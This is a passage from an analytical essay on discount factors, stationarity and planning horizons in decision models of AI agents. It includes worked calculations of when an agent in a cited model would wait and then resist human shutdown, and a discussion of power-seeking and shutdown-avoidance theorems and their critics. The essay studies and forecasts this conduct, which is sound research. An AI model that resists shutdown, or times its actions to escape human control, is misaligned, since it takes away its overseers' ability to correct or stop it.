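The first bracket is always positive, so waiting is better than acting now if and only if never acting is even better. If the agent does wait, it faces the same comparison at the next step and waits again. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made the action less costly or more likely to succeed, for instance because the agent was becoming more capable.

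Some added arithmetic, which is not in the preprint, shows how much difference this makes. Let the action succeed with probability q, cost nothing, and leave the agent with no further reward if it fails. Keep γ at 0.99 and p at 0.01. Acting now is worth 99qr, which is 79.2r when q is 0.8. Waiting one step and then acting, with a success probability of q′, is worth

r + 0.99 × 0.99 × 99q′r, or about r + 97.03q′r

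This is more than 79.2r if q′ is above about 0.806. An agent with an 80% chance of success therefore waits if it expects that chance to rise by more than about 0.6 percentage points by the next step. If q stays at 0.8 forever, the agent acts at once, because 79.2r is more than the 50.25r it would get by never acting.

Small differences in how fast q rises can greatly change when the agent acts. If q starts at 0.8 and rises by half a percentage point per step, the agent acts immediately. If q rises by a full point per step, the agent waits 20 steps, until success is certain, despite about an 18% chance of being shut down in the meantime. In the second case, a modeller who measured q accurately at the start and assumed it was constant would predict the right action, but 20 steps too early.

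A change in the risk of shutdown, p, can also change the forecast. At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, the agent in Saklakov's model does not take the action even if it is free. If p rises to 0.10, the action is worth taking at any cost below about 3.74r. A modeller who fixed p at 0.01 would predict that the agent will never act, and would be wrong if p later rose to 0.10 and the cost were below that limit.

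### Adding the missing quantity to the state

The usual repair, also used for seasonal demand, is to put whatever is changing into the state. If q can take the 21 values 0.80, 0.81 and so on up to 1.00, the modeller replaces the single state "running under human control" with 21 states, one per value. The rules for moving between these states are the same at every step, and so is the best policy, which is to wait while q is below 1 and act when it reaches 1. The enlarged model is stationary, even though the agent it describes does nothing for 20 steps and then acts.

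If a model isn't stationary because the task ends at a fixed time, the modeller can make it stationary by adding the time step to the state. Pardo and colleagues picture the result as a stack of ordinary planning models, one for each time step, in which every action takes the agent to the next model. More formally, *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats a problem with S states and H steps as a special case of an ordinary problem with S × H states, each of which pairs an original state with a step number.

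The amount of storage needed depends on what changes with the date. With 101 stock levels and 101 possible orders, a full table of transition probabilities has 101 × 101 × 101 entries, or about a million. If only the end date matters, the same table works for every day of the year. The modeller starts on the last day and works backwards, storing a separate set of values for each day, or about 37,000 numbers. If customers' behaviour also changes from day to day, each day needs its own table, for a total of about 376 million entries.

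Someone also has to estimate all those entries. In *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2022) report that when an agent learns by repeating an H-step task, letting the rules vary by step multiplies the regret (the reward lost while learning, compared with the best policy) by √H. For a task with 365 daily steps, this factor is about 19. They describe it as unavoidable because there are H times as many quantities to learn.

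Each further variable multiplies the number of states. One product with 101 stock levels gives 101 states, two products give 10,201, and 21 products give more than 10⁴². Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that it often rules out exact solutions, and that reinforcement learning can instead estimate values from samples without going through every state. However, steady convergence is then no longer guaranteed in general, and a learning algorithm can settle on a poor policy without warning. In Rawat's simulations, exact methods generally did at least as well as reinforcement learning wherever they were feasible. A modeller may therefore do better with a small stationary model that leaves something out than with a large one that nobody can solve.

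Adding variables to the state can in principle account for any dependence on the past. Pitis groups all histories that end in the same state and leave the agent with the same preferences, then treats each group as a new state. This restores the assumption that only the present state matters, but there may be infinitely many groups even if the original model had only a few states.

### Signs that a stationary model is wrong

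The clearest sign that a stationary model doesn't hold is that the agent behaves differently on different dates in what the model treats as the same state. If the shop agent repairs the fridge promptly for 363 days and leaves it broken for the last two, the state should probably include the number of days left. A missing variable other than the date can produce the same pattern. For example, the agent may have left the fridge broken because a replacement was already on its way. Variation alone is weak evidence because an agent that chooses at random also behaves differently from day to day, but its choices should not vary systematically with the date.

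The problem can show up in rewards even when it doesn't show up in actions. In a task where a simulated cart balances a pole for a limited time, Pardo and colleagues compared agents that knew the time with agents that didn't. Those that knew the time learned that the expected future reward falls as the end approaches. The others learned a single average, which was too low near the start and too high near the end. To look for the same error, a modeller with a long enough record can split it into early and late halves and compare what followed each state in the two halves.

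A stationary model may also pass every test on a weak agent and fail on a stronger one. On several simulated walking and running tasks, Pardo and colleagues' agents without a clock at first did as well as those with one, but then stopped improving. Early on, most of them fell over long before the time limit, so being unable to see it made little difference. As they got better, they reached the limit more often, and situations that looked the same to them began to lead to different rewards.

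Inaction is harder to interpret. In Saklakov's model, if a capable agent doesn't take the action at one step, it never will, provided that γ, p and C stay the same. An observer who trusted the model would be no more worried after 20 uneventful steps than after one. But if the agent's chance of success had been rising by a percentage point per step, the agent would act at the 21st step.

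## Choosing the planning horizon and the form of discounting

Whether an agent in Saklakov's model resists shutdown depends heavily on the discount factor γ, so a forecaster who uses such a model needs to know what γ represents. It may represent the agent's impatience or the chance that the process ends, or the modeller may have included it to make the mathematics work.

### What γ stands for

Suppose the shop agent can buy a freezer for $1,000 that will bring in $9 a day from tomorrow. With γ = 0.99 per day, the income is worth 9 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = $891 today, so the model predicts that the agent won't buy it.

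If γ describes impatience, the agent cares less about later money simply because it is later. It turns the freezer down even if it is certain to run the shop for another ten years.

If γ reflects the risk of ending, the agent may care about next year's dollars as much as today's but doubt that it will be there to earn them. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) justifies exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies the weight by γ, by assuming that the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step. On this reading, γ = 0.99 means that the shop has a 1% chance of closing for good each day. The forecaster should then expect only about 37% of such shops to be open after 100 days, a prediction that wouldn't follow if γ reflected impatience. The forecast also depends on facts outside the agent. If a secure lease cuts the daily risk to 0.1%, the income is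 worth $8,991 and the agent buys the freezer.

In Saklakov's model, p already covers the risk that people will shut the agent down. A modeller who also used γ to represent that risk would count it twice and would overlook that the agent removes the risk by resisting.

Often, though, γ is used for convenience. An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, and a γ below 1 keeps it finite as long as the rewards are bounded. According to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), economists adopted the standard form because it was tractable, and Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed the "arbitrariness" of its assumptions. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) notes that some applications use γ only to make a learning algorithm converge or to reduce the variance of its estimates. Pitis adds that nobody has established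 that a fixed γ is suitable for general use.

When γ is only a modelling convenience, a forecast that changes with it reflects the modeller's choice rather than the agent. The forecaster should try several values and keep only the predictions that hold for all of them. This rules out the freezer prediction, which reverses once γ exceeds about 0.991.

### The length of the planning horizon

The weights on all present and future rewards add up to

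1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

To see why, call the sum S. Everything after the first term is γ times the whole sum, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 the total is 100, the same as if the agent gave full weight to 100 steps and none to anything later, so its planning horizon is 100 steps. If γ is the probability of surviving each step, S is also the number of rewards the agent can expect to collect.

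The weight on rewards falls gradually, with no sharp cutoff at the horizon. Rewards from step H onwards have a combined weight of γᴴ/(1 − γ), a fraction γᴴ of the total. With γ = 0.99, that fraction is about half after 69 steps and 1% after 459. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) defines the effective horizon as the number of steps after which half the weight is left, so the same agent has a horizon of 69 steps by that definition and 100 by the formula 1/(1 − γ).

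A reward beyond the horizon can still affect what the agent does if it is large enough. In *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Denis (2019) considers an agent that can stay where it is for a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent stays if ε is greater than γᴴ. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, it stays when the better place is 459 or more steps away. If γ is 0.9, which Denis says is close to what most researchers use, it stays when the distance is 44 steps or more. For the agent to walk 1,000 steps with the same ε, γ would have to be above about 0.9954. A modeller who doesn't know how far away the best rewards are can't be sure that any particular γ is high enough.

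### A wine that keeps improving

A bottle of wine is worth t/(t + 1) if the agent drinks it on day t: 1/2 on day 1, 2/3 on day 2, and closer and closer to 1 after that. Seen from day 0, drinking on day t is worth γᵗ × t/(t + 1). Waiting from day t to day t + 1 multiplies this by

γ × (t + 1)² / (t(t + 2))

Since t(t + 2) is (t + 1)² − 1, the wait is worthwhile when (1 − γ)(t + 1)² is less than 1, or when t + 1 is less than 1/√(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 the limit is 10, so days 9 and 10 tie for best. With γ = 0.9999 the limit is 100, so days 99 and 100 tie. The planning horizon is a hundred times as long, 10,000 days instead of 100, but the agent waits only about ten times as long because the wine improves more and more slowly.

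With γ = 1, no day is best because each is worse than the next. An agent that always waits for something better never drinks, which is worse than drinking on any day. The philosopher John Pollock posed this problem in a 1983 paper on maximising expected value. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes his description of an "EverBetter Wine" and his question of when we should drink it. The agent's preferences are consistent, but the rule "never choose an option if a better one is available" excludes every option. A model with γ = 1 therefore can't predict the day, and the forecaster has to know something else about the agent, such as how it stops an endless search.

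Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, found the same problem in the theory of ideal learning agents. In his example, an agent that works s days in a row may then take s² days off, and it gets a reward of 1 for each day off but none for working. An agent that will live for 110 days does best to work for 10 and rest for 100, and one that will live for 10,100 days should work for 100 first. If we let the lifetime grow without limit, the agent works forever and gets no reward. Repeatedly working two days and resting four would have given it a reward on two days out of three. Hutter summarizes the problem as "immortal agents are lazy", although the agent in this example postpones rest rather than work.

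The agent fails because it always takes the first step of a plan for a very long life, and every such plan starts with more work. Patience alone doesn't cause the failure. The agent could work one day and rest one, work two and rest four, work three and rest nine, and so on, and in the long run it would rest almost every day.

Other ways of weighing the future give other answers for the wine:

| Choice | What it ignores | When the agent drinks |
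|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date, day m | Everything after day m | Day m |
| Moving horizon of today and tomorrow | Everything after tomorrow | Never, though it always plans to drink tomorrow |
| Exponential discounting, γ = 0.99 | Nothing entirely, but only 1% of the weight falls after 459 steps | Day 9 or 10 |
| General discounting, weight 1/(k(k + 1)) on day k | Nothing entirely, but days far beyond the agent's present age count for little | Day 1, if the agent is as new as the bottle |
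| Average reward | Any finite stretch | No preference |
| Blackwell optimality (best for every γ close enough to 1) | How long a higher average takes to arrive | No best day |

### Moving horizons and general discounting

An agent with a moving horizon always looks the same number of steps ahead. Model predictive control works this way, as do many game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. Suppose an agent counts only today's and tomorrow's rewards, with equal weight. On day 1 it sees that a bottle of wine will be worth more on day 2, so it plans to drink it then. On day 2 it makes the same comparison with day 3 and postpones again. Lattimore and Hutter, who use this example, add that such behaviour seems rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward endless postponement.

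A sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices, does drink the wine. It waits if it expects to drink tomorrow; otherwise it drinks now, because it gives no weight to anything after tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter show that exactly two policies are consistent with this: drink on odd days, or drink on even days. The wine is therefore gone by day 2, but the model doesn't determine whether the agent drinks it on day 1 or day 2.

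Under Hutter's general discounting, each date has a fixed weight. Hutter recommends weights that fall roughly with the square of the date, such as 1/(k(k + 1)) for day k. The total weight from day k onwards is then 1/k, and half of that is left on day 2k. The agent's effective horizon therefore equals its age, so an agent that is ten days old has a horizon of ten days. Hutter compares this to people, who at the age of k years usually don't plan for more than perhaps the next k. With these weights, the modeller doesn't have to pick a fixed time scale like 1/(1 − γ).

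The drawback is that the agent's age affects what it does. An agent that is ten days old waits 2 days before drinking a new bottle of the wine, while one that is a thousand days old waits 22. A modeller who left age out of the state would see two agents with the same rule behave differently in the same situation.

A growing horizon also affects learning. Suppose the shop agent must learn by trial which of two suppliers is better. Hutter cites a result that for any γ below 1, even an agent that learns and plans perfectly can settle on the worse supplier, because at some point the discounted benefit of another trial is smaller than the reward lost by running it. With the recommended weights, the benefit of finding the better supplier keeps growing as the agent gets older, and in problems of this kind its performance approaches the best possible.

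### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

A modeller can also drop discounting and rank policies by their average reward per step over an endless future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes this as an alternative to discounting rather than a form of it. In the drinks fridge example, if the agent repairs the fridge promptly, it trades for five days on average between $50 repairs, and the shop earns (5 × 100 − 50)/6 = $75 a day. If the agent leaves the fridge faulty for ten years before it starts repairing it promptly, the average is also $75. A finite loss doesn't change an average over endless time, so this objective can predict the agent's eventual habits but not how long it takes to adopt them.

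Hutter proves that the average reward and the discounted value of the future (divided by the total weight) converge to the same limit as time passes, provided both converge. This holds for any sequence of rewards and for any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum. But it concerns rewards that an agent has already chosen, and γ may still affect which rewards it chooses.

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best, or tied for best, for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy always achieves the highest possible average reward. When several policies tie on average reward, Blackwell optimality also counts finite gains and losses, so it rules out the ten years with a faulty fridge.

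Every model with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. In outline, the value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies, plotted against γ, are either identical or cross only finitely many times. Only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, so there is a last crossing below 1, after which the ranking no longer changes. The wine, however, can be drunk on any of infinitely many days. Drinking on day t and drinking on day t + 1 are equally good at γ = 1 − 1/(t + 1)², and these crossings approach 1 as t grows, so there is no Blackwell-optimal day.

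Grand-Clément and Petrik ask how close γ has to be to 1. They define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which the best policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. For the fridge, some algebra gives 15/22, or about 0.68. The agent leaves a faulty fridge alone when γ is below that value and always repairs it when γ is above, so a forecaster who isn't sure whether γ is 0.8 or 0.999 can make the same prediction in either case. If the wine stopped improving on day 1,000, drinking it that day would be Blackwell-optimal, but the Blackwell discount factor would be 0.999999, which corresponds to a planning horizon of a million days.

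The definition requires that no other policy ties for best at a higher γ. An example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, put into dollars, shows why. The agent can take one of three offers:

- $1 today
- $6 tomorrow, followed by a loss of $8 the day after
- about $2.67 tomorrow, followed by a loss of about $1.78 the day after

The $6 offer is worth more than $1 today only if γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. The $2.67 offer is worth exactly $1 at γ = 3/4 and less at any other value. Taking the $1 is therefore a best choice for every γ of 1/2 or more, but a modeller who solved the problem at γ = 3/4 might get the $2.67 offer as the answer, because the two are tied there. This tie is why the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4.

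The same example shows that the best choice can change and then change back as γ rises. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct models with only two policies in which this happens any number of times. Getting the same answer at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 is therefore some evidence that a prediction doesn't depend on γ, but not proof.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also give a formula for a γ that is certain to be high enough, using only the number of states, the size of the rewards and the fractions used to write the probabilities and rewards. For the two-state fridge, the formula gives a γ about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁴ below 1, although anything above 0.68 would do. The formula proves that an algorithm for discounted problems can always find a Blackwell-optimal policy, but is a poor guide to choosing γ in practice. They expect that tighter bounds are possible for particular models.

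### Preferences that reverse

Exponential discounting treats a one-day delay the same whenever it occurs. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward r that is D days away is worth r/(1 + hD), so a day's delay matters a great deal now and very little a month from now.

Let h be 0.2 per day, and let the agent choose between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. On day 0, the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or about $15.28, and the $100 is worth 100/7, or about $14.29, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. On day 25, both are worth $50. On day 30, the $100 is worth its full amount and the $110 is worth only 110/1.2, or about $91.67, so the agent takes the $100. Lattimore and Hutter cite experimental evidence that many people reverse their preference between these two offers. With exponential discounting, the agent compares $110 × γ with $100 on every day, so its preference never changes.

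A reversal can leave an agent worse off than if it had done nothing. In an example by Skalse and Abate, with h = 1 per step, an agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (30). At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home and never uses the membership.

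Whether hyperbolic weights lead to a reversal depends on what they stand for. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) treats a discount function as the probability that a reward is still available after a given time. The hazard rate is the chance of losing the reward in the next moment if it is still there, and a constant hazard rate gives exponential discounting. Hyperbolic discounting corresponds to a hazard rate that falls over time, as it does for an agent that is unsure of the risk at first but grows more confident the longer nothing goes wrong.

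Suppose that on day 0 the agent thinks the daily hazard rate is 0.2 on average but could be much lower or higher, following an exponential distribution. The probability that the offers are still open after D days is 1/(1 + 0.2D). If they are still open on day 30, the agent has learned that the risk is probably small, and it puts the chance that they last one more day at 35/36. The $110 is now worth about $106.94 to it, so it waits as planned. An impatient agent with the same weights on day 0 takes the $100, because it restarts the curve each day and so always gives tomorrow a weight of 1/1.2.

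The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, exponential discounting is the only form that never leads to a reversal. To keep its plans, the agent must compare rewards on two successive days in the same way however far off they are, so each further day of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, γ.

Lattimore and Hutter extend this to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent never reverses its plans, in any environment, if and only if the relative weights of any two future dates stay the same as it gets older. A fixed end date and exponential discounting both meet this condition. Hyperbolic discounting fails it if the agent restarts the discount curve each day, as does a moving horizon that weights all dates within it equally. A modeller who wants the agent to keep to its plans and disregard its own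 age has to use exponential discounting, which is one reason stationary models rely on it.

Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the value an agent loses by changing its plans is at most the sum of the step-to-step changes in its weights, plus a small remainder. Rounding errors in γ are therefore harmless, and so is cutting off an exponentially discounted plan at a distant enough step. In the wine example, even a very early cut-off is harmless if the agent discounts exponentially. With γ = 0.99, an agent that looks only at today and tomorrow drinks on day 9 or 10, just as it would if it looked ahead forever, whereas an agent that gives the two days equal weight never drinks.

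## Which discount rate to give an AI agent, and what depends on it

A forecaster choosing a discount factor for a particular AI agent needs evidence of how the agent weighs earlier rewards against later ones. The simplest way to get it is to offer the agent choices between sums of money paid at different times.

### What language models choose

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave four language models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later, and used the answers to estimate each model's daily discount rate, h in the hyperbolic formula. People in the control group of an earlier study had a rate of 0.013, which makes $100 in 100 days worth about $43 today. Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B had a rate of 0.0016, which makes the same $100 worth about $86 today,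 and Qwen3-4B had a rate of 0.0025. The paper reports that the models' rates were 3 to 8 times lower than the human rate, but the 3 comes from Qwen3-4B answering in the role of a heroin patient. Without an assigned role, the models' rates were 5 to 8 times lower.

A different procedure gave nearly the opposite result. Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum in each question to find where the two Qwen3 models changed their answers. For Qwen3-4B they found such a point in 26 of the 27 questions, and the median rate it implied was 0.018, above the human figure. For Qwen3-8B they found one in only 8 questions, with a median of 0.057. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today. In the role of a heroin patient, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose the later sum when it was $925, and gave almost the same reasons both times. The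 comparison with people isn't exact, because the human figure comes from the ordinary questionnaire, but the same model can look more or less patient than people depending on the format.

Some models' choices fit neither an exponential nor a hyperbolic discount curve. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families sums of up to $85 with delays of up to 180 days. Under either curve, a longer wait requires a larger premium. Most of the models, including several that reason before they answer, did not show this pattern. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning, longer delays seemed to require a smaller premium, so neither γ nor h can describe its choices. Qwen3-8B did show the pattern, though it discounted short delays only weakly.

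Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models account for a deadline. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and usually stated the date at which the outcome would count. If that date is one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time. Only frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose it 95–100% of the time. Qwen3-4B chose it 24% of the time, and a later version of that model chose it about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option came first.

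The researchers attribute the Claude models' success to a simple cutoff rule of taking the early sum if the date is less than ten years away and the late sum otherwise. But a model that understood the offers would do the same, since the late sum arrives after exactly ten years. The test can't separate these two explanations for Claude Opus 4.7, whose answers hardly depended on the order of the options even at 20 and 50 years. The smaller Claude models' answers did depend on the order at those longer dates, so the evidence that they understood the offers is weaker.

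### Why these answers may not reveal an agent's horizon

Neither study observed agents at work, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave to future research. There are several reasons to doubt that an agent's answers would match its behaviour.

Choices about money partly reflect interest rates. Someone who can borrow at 5% a year should take $110 in a year over $100 today, even if they want to spend the money now, because they can borrow $100, repay $105 and keep $5. A model trained on a lot of economics may give the patient answer for this reason. The model also receives none of the money, and its answers can follow a role instead of a preference. Qwen3-8B with reasoning, in the role of a heroin patient, chose to wait in 22 of the 27 questions and wrote about staying focused on its recovery.

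The units also differ, because the questionnaire measures delay in days and an agent's work consists of steps such as orders and messages. An agent that loses track of its deliveries may also act as if it had a short planning horizon, even if its answers to the questionnaire indicate patience.

A purchase in a simulated shop would be more direct evidence. Suppose a freezer costs $900, brings in $9 a day from tomorrow and has no resale value, and the run ends on a known date. An agent that doesn't discount should buy the freezer whenever more than 100 days of income remain. If an agent buys it only when more than 200 days remain, a γ of about 0.992 per day fits its behaviour. The experimenter would also need to check that the agent had calculated the income correctly, because an arithmetic mistake could produce the same cutoff.

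### The discount factor used in training

A developer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning chooses a γ, but that number may not describe the trained agent. During training, γ determines how much credit an action gets for rewards that come later in the same episode. Training produces a policy, and different values of γ can produce the same one. In the drinks fridge example, any γ above about 0.68 leads to the same repairs, so nobody could work out the developer's γ by watching the agent.

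A γ of 1 in training doesn't imply an unlimited planning horizon either. If every training episode lasts an hour, the agent never receives a reward for anything that happens after that hour. How it will treat next month's profits depends on how it generalises from what it learned, not on γ alone.

Language models that learn to solve mathematical problems often get a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) takes undiscounted training (γ = 1) as its baseline and discounts the reward to make the models' reasoning shorter. A model that writes K tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning before a correct answer receives γᴷ instead of 1. The paper does not discount the reward for correct formatting.

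On school mathematics problems, this cut the average response of Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at about 91%. On olympiad problems, the average response of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 1,060 tokens to 708, and its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%. In a test with a smaller model, lower values of γ shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy.

An invented example shows how close to 1 such a γ has to be. Suppose careful reasoning takes 200 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time, and quick reasoning takes 100 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. The careful method earns more if

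0.9 × γ²⁰⁰ > 0.8 × γ¹⁰⁰

which requires γ to be above about 0.9988. With γ = 0.998 the planning horizon is 500 tokens, well beyond the end of either answer, yet training would still favour the quick method. Ayoub and colleagues therefore lower γ only as far as they can without losing accuracy in training. A step in this calculation is a token, so γ acts as a price on longer reasoning. They did not test whether the training also changes how a model trades this week's profit against next year's.

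Researchers can also try to change a model's time preference after training. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a vector to the activations of a small Qwen3 model while it was running. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one rose about 3.4-fold, but a slightly stronger setting made the model's writing worse. They call the evidence suggestive.

### When it pays to let resources grow

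A forecaster can work out which predictions depend on γ even without a reliable estimate of it. One such prediction is whether an agent will use its resources now or invest them.

Suppose a unit of some resource brings a reward of 1 whenever the agent uses it, and grows by a fraction g at each step until then. Using it now is worth 1. Waiting one step and using it then is worth γ(1 + g), so the agent should invest if

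γ(1 + g) > 1

With g = 3%, the left side is 1.0197 at γ = 0.99, so the agent invests. At γ = 0.95 it is 0.9785, so the agent uses the resource at once. The two choices are equally good at γ = 1/1.03, or about 0.971, which is a planning horizon of about 34 steps. In general, the agent invests if its planning horizon is longer than 1 + 1/g steps.

The discount factor γ and the rate of return must refer to the same length of step. A deposit that earns 3% a year grows by only about 0.008% a day, so an agent prefers it to using the money immediately only if its daily γ is above about 0.99992. At γ = 0.99 per day, the agent turns down any investment that returns less than about 1% a day.

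If the condition holds forever, the agent never uses the resource, because waiting one more step is always better. A more realistic model gives each extra unit less value when the agent is already using a lot. Let the reward be the logarithm of the amount used, so that an extra unit is worth 1/c when the agent uses c. Suppose it uses c today and c′ tomorrow. Moving a small amount from today to tomorrow then costs 1/c per unit and gains γ(1 + g)/c′. Under the best plan these are equal, which gives

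c′ = γ(1 + g)c

The agent now uses some of its stock at every step, and the amount it uses and the stock that remains are each multiplied by γ(1 + g) per step. With g = 3%, the stock grows to about seven times its original size after 100 steps if γ = 0.99, but shrinks to about a ninth if γ = 0.95. In the first step, one stock grows by about 2% and the other shrinks by about 2%, so a forecaster who saw only that step would find it hard to tell the two agents apart by the size of their stock.

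If the agent also risks losing all its resources, with probability p at each step, the condition for investing becomes γ(1 − p)(1 + g) > 1. With γ = 0.99, g = 3% and p = 3%, the left side is about 0.989, so investing is no longer worthwhile. Removing the risk would make it worthwhile again, which gives a patient agent a reason to protect what it has.

### Theorems about resources and options

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved a related result about taking resources. In their model, an agent needs resources to act in the parts of the world it cares about, and is indifferent to some other region. If it can extract more resources from that region than it uses up in doing so, and has a use for the surplus, its best plan doesn't leave the region alone.

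If the surplus arrives late, discounting can reverse this conclusion. Suppose an agent spends 10 units now to get 30 units D steps later. With γ = 0.99, this is worth doing if the delay is at most 109 steps. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 10 steps.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that keep their options open. It defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by the best reward an agent can get from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

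In one example, an agent has to enter a left or a right room and can't come back. Each room has two places beyond its entrance. The agent can stay in either place in the right room, but in only one in the left room. If a set of rewards makes the left room strictly better, swapping the rewards between matching places in the two rooms makes the right room strictly better, because the agent can do everything there that it could do on the left. So among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to the states, at least as many favour the right room as the left.

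This result holds for every γ, but only if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, including its timing. Turner and colleagues have another theorem that applies more widely but covers only agents that maximise average reward, which they treat as the case γ = 1. If such an agent can reach more than one state where it could stay forever, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them. In planning models, shutdown is usually a state of this kind, and no other state can be reached from it, so these agents avoid it for most rewards.

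An example that is not in the paper shows what happens between the two cases. An agent can shut down and receive the reward of the "off" state at every later step. Or it can walk down a corridor for k steps, then choose one of nine rooms and stay there. The reward in each state is again an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the weighted average of the rewards after the agent sets off, the best room has a weight of γᵏ and an expected reward of 0.9, and the corridor has the remaining weight and an expected reward of 0.5. The probability that shutting down is better is therefore

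1 − [0.9γᵏ + 0.5(1 − γᵏ)] = 0.5 − 0.4γᵏ

| γ | Corridor of 1 step | Corridor of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.9999 | 10% | 10% |

An agent with a low γ doesn't avoid shutdown to keep distant options open, but it is no more likely than chance to shut down. If the options are only one step away, the agent still has a strong tendency to avoid shutdown, even at γ = 0.9.

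Turner and colleagues prove that an action that strictly increases power at a discount rate of γ = 1 also increases it at values close enough to 1. They leave the question of how often such an action is optimal at those values to later work. They also give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Their claim that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

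### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such theorems do not show that AI agents are likely to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that finds power useful may likewise have other goals that outweigh it.

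He objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems concern avoiding shutdown, not seeking control over humanity. An agent can keep its options open without taking everyone else's resources, and disempowering people might even reduce its options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. This is a serious gap in an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. It matters less to a forecaster who only wants to know whether an agent will resist shutdown, since the theorems address that question directly.

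Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. So either designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

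A defender could answer that an agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike, so they should count as a single state. In the corridor example, a Dreamland with one shared reward would be no more attractive than the "off" state. The defender would keep the prediction about shutdown but concede much of Thorstad's point, because the modeller has to know something about what the agent values to decide which states to count separately.

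His remaining objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it actually has, so an agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its rewards would lead it to do something else. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They present the count as a guide for someone with no prior information about the reward function. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one, but add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. A forecaster who knows how an agent was trained should therefore give that knowledge more weight than the count.

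### Does a short horizon make an agent harmless?

If power is useful mainly in the long run, a designer might try to make an agent safe by giving it a short planning horizon. Koen Holtman has proposed a planner that chooses its actions as if the world ended after a fixed number of steps. Michael Cohen and colleagues have described a "myopic" agent that maximizes only its reward in the current episode. It works in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends if the operator opens the door, so the agent can't use influence over the outside world to increase its reward for that episode.

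An obvious objection is that an agent with a short horizon can still accumulate resources over many short steps. The agent that gives equal weight to today and tomorrow, and none to later days, never drinks the improving wine. For the same reason, it never uses a resource that grows by 3% a day. After 100 days it has 19 times as much as it started with, although it has never looked more than a day ahead. An agent with γ = 0.95 has a planning horizon of 20 days, but would have used everything on the first day. Whether the agent waits depends here on the weight it gives tomorrow relative to today, which can be high even if its horizon is very short.

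A fixed end to each episode prevents this particular failure. In a 20-step episode with the same growth, the agent invests until the last step, when it has about 1.75 times what it started with. It then uses everything, because it has no reason to save for the next episode.

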